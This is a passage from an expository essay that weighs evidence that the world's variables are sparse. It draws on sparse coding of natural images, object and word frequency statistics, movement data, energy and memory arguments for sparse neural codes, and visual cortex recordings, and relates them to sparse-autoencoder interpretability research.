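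Here σ is a scaling constant, and the two terms play the same roles as in the sparse autoencoder's loss. For S(x), Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), with similar results. All three give a smaller penalty when the activity is in one coefficient than when it is spread over several. With the logarithm and σ = 1, a coefficient of 5 has a penalty of log 26, or about 3.3. Two coefficients of 3.54 have the same total energy but a combined penalty of about 5.2.

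One can also interpret the cost in terms of probabilities, as George Harpur pointed out to them. Suppose that each image is a weighted sum of patterns plus Gaussian noise, and that the coefficients are independent, with a probability density proportional to e^(−S). The coefficients that minimize E are then the most probable ones given the image, if λ is twice the variance of the noise (again with σ = 1). The penalty corresponds to a prior, an assumption about the coefficients made before seeing the image. The penalty |x| corresponds to a Laplace distribution, and log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails.

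Neither distribution gives any special probability to exactly zero, so under the prior the coefficients are "sparse" only in the looser sense that they are usually close to zero. They are also independent under the prior, which matters for the objections below.

Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the algorithm holds the patterns fixed and adjusts the coefficients for one image. Each coefficient changes according to how well its pattern matches the image, how much of that match other active patterns already account for, and the penalty, which pulls it towards zero. Suppose an image consists of pattern φ₁ alone, and φ₂ overlaps with φ₁ by 0.8. The match alone would give φ₂ a coefficient a₂ of 0.8. But as a₁ rises towards 1, the algorithm subtracts the part of the match that φ₁ accounts for, and a₂ falls to about zero.

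In the second step, the algorithm changes the patterns to reduce the reconstruction error. It takes the difference between the image and its reconstruction, multiplies it by a pattern's coefficient, and adds a small fraction of the result to that pattern. If the same piece of an edge is missing from the reconstruction in image after image where a pattern is strongly active, the pattern gradually takes on that piece. The algorithm also adjusts the length of each pattern to keep the variance of its coefficient constant, whereas a sparse autoencoder fixes the length of its directions at 1.

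The first step also works with an overcomplete set of patterns, since the penalty selects among the possible combinations. Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), the paper that interpretability researchers cite, examines this case in more detail. Because only the patterns needed for a given image become active, a coefficient is no longer a simple weighted sum of the pixels. Lewicki and Sejnowski's *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* also treats overcomplete patterns as a probabilistic model, and argues that more patterns allow a better approximation of the data's distribution.

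### What the algorithm found

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images for which they knew the right answer. They made one set from sparse pixels, another from sparse waves, and a third from overlapping Gabor functions. The algorithm started from random patterns and recovered the correct ones each time. So if images are sums of independent sparse patterns, the method can find those patterns, at least in these small cases. In the pixel set, each pixel's brightness followed a Laplace-type distribution, so even here "sparse" did not require exact zeros.

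They then trained 192 patterns on 16×16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs taken in the American northwest. They had filtered the photographs to even out the strengths of the spatial frequencies and remove the highest ones. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the patterns were short, oriented stripes at particular places in the patch. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells in the visual cortex.

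This dictionary has 192 patterns and a patch has 256 pixels, so by that count the dictionary is not overcomplete. But the filter also reduced the number of dimensions that matter, so the dictionary may have been slightly overcomplete in practice. It was still far less overcomplete than the dictionaries of language models, which can have hundreds of times more directions than dimensions.

To measure the gain in sparseness, Olshausen and Field compared the learned patterns with the random ones from the start of training, using the same penalty. The kurtosis of the coefficients was 20 for the learned patterns and 7.0 for the random ones. They probably use the scale on which a Gaussian scores 0, because they remark that even the random patterns had "positive kurtosis", and kurtosis is always positive on the other scale. The entropy of a coefficient, the number of bits needed to record its value,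 fell from 4.6 bits with the random patterns to 4.0 with the learned ones.

Olshausen and Field attribute the kurtosis found with random patterns to the "sparsification" itself, meaning that the penalty pushes small coefficients towards zero whatever the patterns are. This effect can be large even when the data are completely dense. Suppose the patterns are at right angles, the penalty is λ|a|, and the match between each pattern and the image is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The best coefficient is the match moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if the match is smaller than λ/2 in magnitude. With λ = 2, 68% of the coefficients are exactly zero, and the kurtosis of all the coefficients is about 12, or 9 on the scale where a Gaussian has 0.

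A histogram with a sharp peak at zero is therefore weak evidence about the images if the method includes a penalty of this kind. The difference between 20 and 7.0 is better evidence, because the penalty was the same in both cases. The shapes of the patterns are also evidence, because the cost function has no term for edges, stripes or location.

### How much sparser than plain decorrelation?

Random patterns are easy to beat. A harder comparison uses other patterns that suit the data, and it should avoid any penalty that changes the coefficients.

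Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, made such a comparison with 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Their filters compute each coefficient directly as a weighted sum of the pixels. Many different sets of filters give uncorrelated outputs with equal variance, and rotating one set produces the others. One such set is the principal components, rescaled to equalise the variance of their outputs. Another is zero-phase whitening, or ZCA, in which each filter has a centre one pixel wide and a surround of opposite sign.

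Independent component analysis looks for the rotation that makes the outputs independent as well as uncorrelated. Bell and Sejnowski's version passes each output through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the filters until the combined results spread as evenly as possible over their range. This gives independent outputs if the function has the right shape for the underlying variables.

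Most of the resulting filters were localized and oriented, like those of Olshausen and Field, even though Bell and Sejnowski had optimized for independence instead of sparseness. But their S-curve suits variables with high kurtosis, so their method also assumes sparseness to some extent. They say that without this assumption, the method would find a few components with lower kurtosis than a Gaussian, though most would still have higher kurtosis.

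The average kurtosis was 13.0 for the independent components, 7.5 for ZCA and 6.7 for principal components, on the scale where a Gaussian scores 3. All three averages are above 6, the kurtosis of a Laplace variable. Neither ZCA nor principal component analysis optimizes for sparseness, so much of the sparseness comes from the images themselves.

Kurtosis alone doesn't show clearly how much the independent components gain, because a few very large values can strongly affect it. Assuming a shape for the distributions makes it possible to convert the kurtosis values into bits. Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, mention that researchers often use a generalized Laplace distribution for the outputs of similar filters, with a density proportional to exp(−|y/s|^p). If Bell and Sejnowski's outputs have this shape, the independent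 components use roughly 0.2 fewer bits per coefficient than ZCA. With the same number of bits, the typical error would be about 12% smaller. This gain is real but modest for filters that are supposed to have found what the images are made of.

### The objection from local contrast

Bell and Sejnowski also respond to Baddeley's 1996 objection that filters can have high kurtosis simply because some parts of a picture have more contrast than others.

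To see how this works, take any filter whose weights add up to zero. On a uniform patch its output is zero, and elsewhere its typical output rises with the contrast. Suppose one tenth of a picture is foliage, where the outputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The rest is smoother, and there the outputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. If s is the local standard deviation, the kurtosis over the whole picture is

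3 × (mean of s⁴) / (mean of s²)² = 3 × 0.1014 / 0.0185 ≈ 16

The kurtosis is only 3 within the foliage and only 3 within the smooth part. The high value for the whole picture comes entirely from mixing the two. The filter can produce that high value without matching an edge or anything else in the picture.

Baddeley also argued that a search for the highest kurtosis would end with filters only two pixels wide. Bell and Sejnowski concede that their results partly support this, since very thin edge detectors dominate their filters, but they doubt that this makes the filters biologically unrealistic. When they used Olshausen's filtered images, the patterns came in a wider range of sizes, so what these methods find depends partly on how one prepares the images.

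Later work supports the main point about contrast. Wainwright and Simoncelli studied wavelet coefficients, which are the outputs of small filters of several sizes. The coefficients are nearly uncorrelated but not independent, because the standard deviation of each one grows with the absolute values of its neighbours. If one filter responds strongly, its neighbours are likely to as well, although you can't tell whether their outputs will be positive or negative.

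Wainwright and Simoncelli explain both this pattern and the heavy tails with a Gaussian scale mixture, in which each coefficient is the product of a Gaussian variable and a hidden positive scale linked to the scales of its neighbours. If this is right, dividing each coefficient by an estimate of its scale should leave something Gaussian, and they show that such a procedure can do this. In *Density Modeling of Images using a Generalized Normalization Transformation*, Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli (2015) later optimized such a transformation as a whole. It filters the image and divides each output by a measure of pooled activity, and they describe it as well suited to making natural images Gaussian.

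The scale need not be sparse either, which is awkward for the sparse-variable hypothesis. In *Modeling Multiscale Subbands of Photographic Images with Fields of Gaussian Scale Mixtures*, Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) multiply two independent random fields, one Gaussian and the other the exponential of a Gaussian, which is always positive. Samples from this model have individual and joint statistics similar to those of wavelet coefficients in photographs. If the logarithm of the scale has a standard deviation of 0.7, the product has a kurtosis of about 21. Two dense variables, the logarithm of the contrast and a Gaussian pattern, can therefore produce the heavy tails that Olshausen and Field took as a sign of sparse variables.

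The shared scale also changes what kind of sparseness the pictures have. Nearly all the filters respond weakly in a smooth part of the picture, while many respond strongly together in the foliage. Many filters can therefore be active in a busy patch even though each has high lifetime kurtosis. This is a milder version of the case in which 10,000 sparse variables all switch on at once.

Local contrast does not explain all of the kurtosis, though. If each patch were just a Gaussian pattern multiplied by one scale, rotating the whitened data would not change their distribution, and the outputs of every set of whitening filters would have the same kurtosis. Bell and Sejnowski measured a kurtosis of 13.0 for the independent components and 7.5 for ZCA. The ZCA filters are the more local of the two, so the difference cannot be explained by smaller filters averaging over less variation in contrast.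 The independent components most likely have higher kurtosis because they match something specific in the pictures, such as edges.

One can also accept the objection and study how contrast varies. In *A Model for Learning Variance Components of Natural Images*, Karklin and Lewicki drop the assumption that coefficients are independent and learn the patterns in the coefficients' variances. They treat the changing contrast as further structure in the image rather than trying to remove it.

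### Objects that hide each other

Both the varying contrast and the edges may arise because most objects are opaque. A "dead leaves" model illustrates this by treating an image as a picture of ground covered by fallen leaves of different sizes and shades, where only the top leaf is visible at each point. Chennubhotla and Jepson write in *Sparse coding in practice* that Ruderman, Huang, Lee and Mumford developed occlusion models of this type that reproduce the scale-invariant statistics of natural scenes, which stay the same at any viewing distance.

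Suppose each leaf in such a picture has a uniform brightness drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Two neighbouring pixels usually lie on the same leaf, so their difference is exactly zero. With probability p, a boundary separates them and their difference is Gaussian. This is the variable from the previous section that is zero except with probability p, so its kurtosis is 3/p. If 10% of neighbouring pairs straddle a boundary, the kurtosis is 30.

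The differences in brightness are sparse because boundaries take up much less of the picture than the surfaces they enclose. This doesn't require any leaf to be rare. Every point has a leaf on it, and brightness itself is dense. Sparse filter outputs may therefore reflect the geometry of opaque surfaces and give very little information about how often dogs or trees appear.

The model also supports part of Baddeley's objection. The contrast is zero inside a leaf and high at its edge, which is an extreme form of varying local contrast. But an edge also has an orientation, so filters aligned with it respond more strongly than others. This would explain why the responses of oriented filters have a higher kurtosis than contrast alone predicts. Unlike the model's leaves, real surfaces have texture and shading, so differences within them are rarely exactly zero.

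However, sparse coding assumes that an image is a sum, which does not fit occlusion, as with the dog in front of the sofa. Chennubhotla and Jepson used tiny artificial images to investigate how occlusion affects sparse coding.

The simplest images have two pixels. Either both pixels lie on one object and have the same brightness, or an edge separates them and each varies separately. A plot of one pixel's brightness against the other's has three arms, one along the diagonal and one along each axis. Sparse coding with three patterns found all three arms. With two patterns, it found two perpendicular directions that each mixed several arms and looked like edge detectors.

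The same thing happened with images of five pixels and at most one edge. The edge can fall in four places, each with a group of pixels on either side, which gives eight independent components. The case with no edge adds a ninth. Sparse coding with nine patterns found all nine components. With only five patterns, it mostly returned ones that looked like edges but combined several components. A learned pattern that resembles an edge may therefore mean that the dictionary is too small.

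Chennubhotla and Jepson made images with a background, a middle object that was sometimes present, and a foreground object that was sometimes present and partly hid the middle one. These three objects produce seven groups of pixels that vary together. For example, the background forms one group when it is alone and another when the middle object covers part of it. The algorithm failed to separate the groups until Chennubhotla and Jepson used principal components to reduce the images to the four dimensions in which they varied. Then it found all seven, but it had no way to identify the three objects that produced them, and more patterns would not solve this problem.

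This example counts against reading a sparse dictionary as a list of the variables in the world. The three objects are real causes, they are few, and two of them are sometimes absent. Yet even though sparse coding works as well as it possibly could here, it produces a list of visible fragments instead of the three objects.

Chennubhotla and Jepson also tried real pictures of a hand making about six different gestures. They reduced the pictures to ten dimensions, then searched for 11 and later 16 components. They had hoped to find separate fingers, but most of the patterns covered the whole hand, with alternating light and dark regions. Plots of the leading coefficients showed none of the arms that sparse variables produce, so the problem may be the assumption of sparseness rather than the algorithm.

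They also describe their experience with faces as negative, although for sparse methods on faces they rely on Marian Bartlett's earlier work with independent component analysis. Her filters looked somewhat like facial features, but the corresponding patterns covered the whole face.

They had more success on both the hands and a set of 400 face pictures with a method that makes the patterns sparse instead of the coefficients. Each pattern may cover only a few pixels, but any number of patterns can be active at once, and the coefficients may be correlated. The resulting patterns were confined to small parts of a hand or face. Six gestures and 400 faces are narrow samples, but the result makes sense. Nearly every picture of a face contains a nose, so a variable for the presence of a nose is almost always on. The pictures differ in the nose's shape and position, which are dense variables.

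## The evidence from objects, movement and language

Noses are less common in a broad collection of photographs than in a collection of faces. Someone can find out how common they are by counting them in the pictures, without using filters or a learned dictionary.

Such counts bear more directly on interpretability than the kurtosis of edge filters does, because interpretability researchers mostly look for variables that people can name. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that latent variables are likely sparse because each image contains only a small fraction of all possible objects. This is true, but partly for the trivial reason that a list of all possible objects can be as long as you like.

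### Counting objects

For *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues collected 328,000 photographs and paid workers to mark objects from 91 categories, such as dog, chair and person. The average picture contains 3.5 of these categories, so the average category appears in 3.8% of pictures.

Other image sets have longer or shorter lists. In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) relabelled COCO photographs with a much larger vocabulary and found 977 categories in the first 5,000 pictures. The averages below for PASCAL VOC and ImageNet come from *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection Challenges, Techniques* (2021), and the average for SUN from *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

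| Image set | Categories on the list | Categories in an average picture | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 20 | 1.4 | 7% |
| COCO | 91 | 3.5 | 3.8% |
| ImageNet (detection) | 200 | 1.7 | 0.85% |
| LVIS | 977 | 3.4 | 0.35% |
| SUN | 3,819 | 9.8 | 0.26% |

The list of categories grows 190-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the number that appear in a picture grows only sevenfold, so the share of listed categories in a picture falls from 7% to 0.26%. COCO and LVIS take their photographs from the same source, but the share is eleven times smaller in LVIS.

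So the share depends mostly on the length of the list. If you replace "dog" with 100 breeds, a picture of one dog still has one active category, but each breed is on average a hundredth as common as "dog" was. Adding general categories has the opposite effect. A canoe is also a boat and a vehicle, so adding those two makes three variables active instead of one.

How often a particular category occurs is more informative, because the frequency of dogs in photographs doesn't depend on what else is on the list. In the 5,000 LVIS pictures, the median category had 9 marked objects, so it was in at most 0.18% of pictures. Most categories are similarly rare in the full training set, where 798 of the 1,203 categories appear in 100 or fewer of the 100,000 images, according to *MosaicFusion* (2023).

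The way researchers build these sets could create some of this sparsity. Gupta and colleagues limited every category to 1% of the images, to avoid spending their budget on outlining people and other very common objects. They also kept a category for an image only if two people had independently given it the same name, so the average of 3.4 categories per picture is too low. But the 1% limit can't explain why the median category is so rare, because that category, at 0.18%, is far below the limit.

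Some of Lin and colleagues' choices raised the number of categories per picture, and others lowered it. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of categories, such as "dog + car", to find cluttered scenes. Only 10% of their pictures contain a single category, compared with over 60% in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, so an ordinary snapshot probably has fewer than 3.5 of their categories. But they left out sky, street, grass and other "stuff" without clear boundaries, and they didn't outline hats, shoes and eyeglasses in the first release because there were too many. These omitted variables are some of the most likely to be dense.

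People are also common. The first release has nearly 270,000 outlined people in about 123,000 pictures. Workers stopped outlining individuals after 10 to 15 in a picture, so at least one picture in seven contains a person, and the true proportion is probably much higher.

SUN is a harder test because it includes walls, floors and sky, and its annotators could use any category they liked. A few categories are very common, with 20,213 marked walls and 16,080 windows, while there are only 179 airplanes. Even if the annotators missed nine out of every ten categories in each picture, the average picture would contain about 98 of the 3,819 categories, or 2.6%. It is therefore quite safe to say that most kinds of object are absent from most photographs, and this doesn't depend much on the details of any one image set.

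These counts only record whether an object is present. Each object present also has a size, position, colour and distance from the camera, and none of these has an obvious resting value.

### Movement

Size and position may still be sparse in the sense that they rarely change. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured this in two sets of videos in which people had already outlined the objects. YouTube-VOS has 2,883 videos of many kinds, and KITTI-MOTS shows pedestrians, partly filmed from cars. For each object, they calculated how much the area of its outline and the horizontal and vertical position of its centre changed from one labelled frame to the next. This gave 234,652 changes for YouTube-VOS and 82,506 for KITTI-MOTS.

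They fitted the changes with the generalized Laplace distribution, which researchers also use for filter outputs. Its exponent α is 2 for a Gaussian and 1 for a Laplace distribution. Smaller values of α give a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails.

| Change in | α, YouTube-VOS | Kurtosis, YouTube-VOS | α, KITTI-MOTS | Kurtosis, KITTI-MOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.44 | 76 | 0.45 | 69 |
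| Horizontal position | 0.52 | 40 | 0.59 | 39 |
| Vertical position | 0.55 | 36 | 0.69 | 65 |

All six values of α are well below 1, so the changes are sparser than a Laplace variable. The kurtosis is even higher than the fitted curves imply, since a distribution with α = 0.5 has a kurtosis of only about 25. In the KITTI-MOTS videos, α also stayed below 1 when Klindt and colleagues compared frames further apart.

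The number of independent movements is smaller than the totals because Klindt and colleagues cut three overlapping windows from each YouTube-VOS video and six from each KITTI-MOTS video. The same step by the same pedestrian can therefore appear several times. But this repetition alone wouldn't produce heavy tails.

Pooling different objects would produce high kurtosis even if each object's changes were Gaussian, as long as the typical size of the changes differed between objects. A parked car barely moves, a running dog moves a lot, and a pedestrian near the camera crosses more pixels per second than one far away. The same effect occurs in filter outputs when contrast varies across a photograph. Most of the measured changes are small and a few are very large, but the measurements don't show how much of this comes from individual objects that rest and then jump, and how much from differences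 between objects.

Klindt and colleagues also point out that the measurements are of flat outlines, not of objects in three-dimensional space, and that the changes are not independent. Someone who walks towards the camera changes in both position and apparent size. Changes in an object's properties can therefore each be sparse and still tend to happen together.

Sparse change, even if it is real, is different from sparse activity. Suppose an object's horizontal position follows a Gaussian distribution, and in each frame the object has a 1% chance of jumping to a new random position and otherwise stays still. The change is zero 99% of the time and has a kurtosis of 300, while the position has a kurtosis of 3 and is practically never zero. Klindt and colleagues likewise assume in their model that positions and sizes are Gaussian and only the changes are sparse.

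They prove that, under these and some other assumptions, pairs of neighbouring frames are enough to identify the underlying variables. This result is encouraging for methods that use the order of the data. A standard sparse autoencoder processes each activation vector separately, so a variable that is always present but rarely changes appears dense.

### Word frequencies

In language, Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that follows this rule exactly, the most common word makes up 8.8% of a text, and only 87 words make up more than 0.1% each. The variable "this word is *w*" is therefore extremely sparse for nearly every word *w*.

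Words would be rare on average even without Zipf's law. Exactly one word occupies each position in a text, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 words the average frequency must be 1 in 50,000, even if all words are equally common. Dividing temperature into 100 intervals makes it sparse in the same way. Under Zipf's law, the frequencies are also very unequal. In the example, 91% of words are rarer than average, and the 87 most common words take up 44% of the text.

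Words are also observed rather than latent. A variable such as "this passage is about clothing" could give rise to hundreds of different words and be much more common than any of them. Still, frequencies seem to be similarly uneven outside language. Gupta and colleagues describe the distribution of object categories in natural images as Zipfian, and kept finding new categories as they labelled more pictures. But people could only label objects they had names for, so these categories are not entirely independent of language.

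### Properties that people list

Psychologists have tried to collect the properties of concepts by asking people to list them. In a property-listing study, a participant sees a word such as "dog" and writes down what is true of dogs, for example that they have tails or bark. Researchers combine the lists, usually dropping properties that only one or two people gave. One widely used collection covers 541 living and non-living things, with lists from about 725 people.

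Such lists look very sparse when arranged as a table with one row per concept and one column per property, because most properties, such as "barks", are listed for only a few concepts. But the procedure almost guarantees this result. If people supply 10 properties for every concept and the study ends up with 2,000 different properties, the average property is listed for 0.5% of concepts, whatever the concepts are like.

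A zero in this table can also mean that a concept has the property but people didn't mention it. Dogs have livers, consist of cells and weigh more than a gram, but people rarely think to list these properties. They favour properties that distinguish one concept from another, and these apply to few concepts. Properties hard to put into words, such as exactly how an animal moves, are also missing. So although the lists are good evidence of what people find worth mentioning about a dog, they are rather poor evidence of how many of the things that could be said about dogs are true.

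### Discourse atoms

Word vectors avoid the problem of asking people, because an algorithm learns them from text. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied sparse coding to 300-dimensional vectors learned from 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They looked for about 2,000 directions that would let them approximate each word's vector as a weighted sum of at most five. They call these directions discourse atoms, because most seem to stand for a topic. One atom lies near "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "symphony", and another near "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol".

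A word with several meanings has different atoms for its different meanings. The five atoms for "tie" lie near words for clothes, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singers atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say the last one or two atoms are often wrong.

Each word uses at most five of the 2,000 atoms, or 0.25%, but Arora and colleagues set that limit themselves. They also tried other limits, including some that varied from word to word, and found that a fixed limit of five worked just as well. They explain that more atoms didn't help because the atoms a word uses are usually quite different from each other, so the squares of their coefficients add up to roughly the squared length of the word's vector. As the number of atoms grows, some coefficients must shrink until they are indistinguishable from noise.

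The same thing would happen to a word that did depend on many atoms. With five equally strong atoms at right angles, each coefficient is about 0.45 times the length of the vector. With 50, each is 0.14 times the length, and the method would probably miss most of them. The explanation shows why the method can't reliably find more than a few atoms, but it doesn't show that a word depends on only a few.

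Arora and colleagues also removed about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless, either because many words used them or because no words were close to them. They suspect that such atoms arise from grammar and very common words, which their model of language can't fully explain. But a dense variable would also appear in this analysis as an atom that many words use, so if grammatical properties were dense, this step would remove them.

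Some of the results don't follow from the limit. When Arora and colleagues repeated the procedure from different random starting points, most of the atoms came out nearly the same. Most coefficients were also positive, although nothing in the procedure required it. This fits the idea that a word's vector reflects the subjects the word occurs with.

They also tested the atoms against a dictionary. For each of 200 words with several meanings, they mixed descriptions of its true senses with descriptions of other words' senses, 20 in all, and had their algorithm pick out the true ones. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Non-native English speakers did about as well. The 200 words have 704 senses in total, an average of 3.5 each, which gives some independent support to the idea that a word has only a few distinct meanings, although lexicographers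 do have to keep their entries short.

All of this evidence concerns words, but the number of atoms active at a given point in a text matters more for the hypothesis. Arora and colleagues say their experiments suggest around three or four, but they don't investigate further.

Sparse descriptions of words are also easier for people to understand, but they aren't necessarily better descriptions of what goes on in people's heads. The 2025 paper by Klindt and colleagues describes a comparison in which Murphy and colleagues (2012) made both sparse and dense vectors from statistics about which words occur together. In a test of how well people could make sense of the individual dimensions, precision was 92% for the sparse vectors and 46% for the dense ones. But both kinds predicted people's behaviour and brain activity about equally well.

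### How much "many" can mean

Object names, word senses and listed properties are things people mention because they are noteworthy. Variables that apply everywhere tend not to appear on such lists. Most English sentences have a tense, and neither past nor present is rare. Every text is formal or informal to some degree, and every token has a position. Sentiment has a plausible zero, since a text can be neutral, but hardly any restaurant reviews are. Every photograph has a lighting level and a camera angle. One could recode each of these variables as a set of sparse ones, but they are dense as people ordinarily describe them.

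There are probably far fewer variables like tense than kinds of object. That is enough to support the hypothesis, which is only that many variables are sparse. Even after allowing for the selection effects, thousands of object categories, names and word senses are absent nearly all the time. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim about what proportion of variables are sparse, because anyone can raise that proportion by dividing categories more finely.

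A large number of sparse variables can also account for relatively little of the variance in a network's activations. Suppose that the variables are independent, that each is either 0 or 1, and that each shifts the activation vector by the same distance when it is on. A balanced variable, which is on half the time, has a variance of 0.25. A variable that is on 0.1% of the time has a variance of about 0.001, so it takes about 250 of them to match one balanced variable. If a network represents 10,000 of these rare variables and 40 balanced ones, 99.6% of its variables are sparse, but the other 0.4% produce about half of the variance in its activations.

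## Why a brain or a network might prefer a sparse code

A brain can use a dense code even when the variables it represents are sparse. Suppose an animal sees exactly one object at a time, drawn from 1,024 equally common kinds. The variable "this is an object of kind 7" is then on about 0.1% of the time. But ten neurons can distinguish all the kinds if each kind has its own pattern of active and silent neurons, and each neuron is then active half the time.

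Conversely, a brain could represent a dense variable such as temperature with a sparse code by assigning a separate neuron to each of the 100 temperature intervals described earlier. Each neuron would then be active only 1% of the time.

Whether the world's variables are sparse is a different question from whether a sparse code is useful to the brain or network doing the coding. Braun's lecture slides *Sparse Coding* (2020) make this distinction, describing sparseness as a statistical property of natural stimuli and sparse coding as a hypothesis about the cortex. In *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, the psychologist Daniel Graham links the two, arguing that because our environment is sparse, any system must also be sparse to understand it efficiently. The ten-neuron code is a counterexample, unless "efficiently" already implies that activity takes a lot of energy or that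 dense codes are hard to use.

*Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) lists four possible advantages of a sparse code: it saves energy, increases the capacity of associative memory, is easier for later stages of processing to read, and makes the structure of the input explicit.

### Energy

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and after each spike they must use energy to pump ions back across their membranes. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates that in rodents, spikes take 47% of the energy used for signalling, their effects on the receiving neurons take 34%, and maintaining the resting voltage takes 13%.

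Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted these estimates to the human cortex, whose neurons are larger and have more connections. A spike there uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. The energy left after the cortex's other needs supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, only 1 neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. When Lennie tried fairly extreme assumptions that all lower the energy used per spike, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, which still allows only about 1 neuron in 53 to send a strong signal.

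This budget limits how many neurons can be active, but it doesn't show what fraction would be best. That depends on how much information the neurons carry for the energy they use. Suppose an active neuron uses r times as much energy as a silent one, and each neuron is independently active with probability p. Information per unit of energy is then highest when

p = (1 − p)^r

With r = 100, the best p is about 3.3%. Lennie estimates that a strong signal uses over 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting voltage, and gives an optimum of about 3%, based on a more general analysis by Levy and Baxter. Even this would take too much energy across the whole cortex at once. If 3% of the neurons in active regions sent strong signals, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active.

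The calculation doesn't depend on what the neurons represent, so an animal in a world of entirely dense variables would have the same reason to keep most of its neurons silent.

### Memory and learning

An associative memory retrieves a whole pattern from part of it, as when a face brings back a name. A simple way to build one is to strengthen the connection between any two neurons that are active together. Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and each pattern activates a random 500 of them. Each pattern strengthens a quarter of the connections, and after ten patterns about 94% are strong, so the network can hardly distinguish stored patterns from new ones.

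If each pattern activates 20 neurons, storing 1,000 patterns strengthens only 32% of the connections. A sparse pattern contains about 138 bits of information and a dense one about 995, but the 1,000 sparse patterns together contain nearly 14 times as much as the ten dense ones.

The size of the advantage depends on how the memory works. In *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, Rolls and Treves (1990) say that sparse coding can increase the capacity of some associative memories, and they use several simple models to examine how general this effect is.

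Sparse activity can also make learning easier. Olshausen and Field's algorithm for images adjusts each pattern using the error left after all the active patterns have contributed. That error isn't available at a connection between two neurons in a brain. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) use a rule that depends only on the activity on either side of a connection and the connection's current strength. They prove that this rule approximates the original one when activity is very sparse and uncorrelated. Their simulated neurons learned to respond to patterns as varied as those that excite simple cells in monkeys.

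### Readout and explicit structure

Some dense codes are difficult for later neurons to use. Suppose two input neurons represent four stimuli as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and an output neuron should fire only for 01 and 10. The output neuron fires if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights works, because if either input alone is enough to make it fire, both together are too. With four input neurons, one per stimulus, the output neuron can respond to any subset of the stimuli. Földiák argues more generally in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* that such a neuron can compute more functions from a sparse code than from a dense one.

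A code with one active neuron at a time needs as many neurons as there are stimuli, but a code that allows a few active neurons at once needs far fewer. A hundred neurons can form 100 patterns with one neuron active and about 75 million with five active.

Sparse codes may also make associations easier to notice, a benefit described in Olshausen's *Sparse coding and invariance in neural systems*. Two units that are each active on 1% of 10,000 inputs would be active together about once by chance, so 20 coincidences would stand out. If each were active on half the inputs, they would coincide about 2,500 times by chance, and an extra 20 would be lost in the random variation.

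Such coincidences are informative only if the units represent something worth knowing. A neuron that responds only to temperatures between 20.1 and 20.3 °C is sparse, but few later stages need the fact it makes explicit. The advantage of explicit structure therefore depends on whether the units represent useful facts about the world, while the savings in energy and memory do not.

### Recordings from visual cortex

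Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from 61 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed the monkeys short films that imitated what a small part of the eye receives as the gaze moves around a natural scene. The smallest films covered only a neuron's receptive field, the region where a stimulus alone can make the neuron fire, and the largest were four times as wide.

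Average lifetime sparseness, measured with a rescaled version of the Treves–Rolls index, rose from 41% for the smallest films to 62% for the largest. The kurtosis of the pooled responses rose from 4.1 to 10.2, and different neurons' responses became less alike. The surroundings shown in the larger films mostly suppressed the neurons, which made their responses more selective.

A neuron that receives a Gaussian signal and stays silent whenever the signal is below average would score 68% on this measure, so a score of 62% doesn't show that a neuron represents anything rare. The increase from 41% to 62% is more informative, because it comes from the same neurons under different conditions.

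Vinje and Gallant concluded that the code is matched to the sparse structure of natural scenes. But when they showed 22 neurons a random sequence of striped patterns, the responses were about as sparse as those to the natural films, so the sparseness they measured doesn't require natural scenes. They suggest the responses were similar because both kinds of stimulus contain oriented patterns.

Later imaging studies covered many more neurons. *A large-scale standardized physiological survey* (de Vries, Lecoq and colleagues, 2019) examined neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing a standard set of stimuli. Its preprint covers nearly 60,000 neurons from six visual areas in 221 mice and describes their responses as "sparse but correlated". The correlations fit badly with the assumption in Olshausen and Field's model that the coefficients are independent.

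When de Vries and colleagues grouped the neurons by how reliably they responded to the stimuli, the largest group did not respond reliably to any of them. Some of these neurons may represent something rare that wasn't on the screen, while others may have little to do with vision. Buchan (2019), in *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse*, warns that responses can also look sparse because of trial-to-trial variation, anaesthesia or the animal's general state. So a silent neuron doesn't necessarily belong to a sparse code for the stimuli.

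### Does the cortex try to be sparse?

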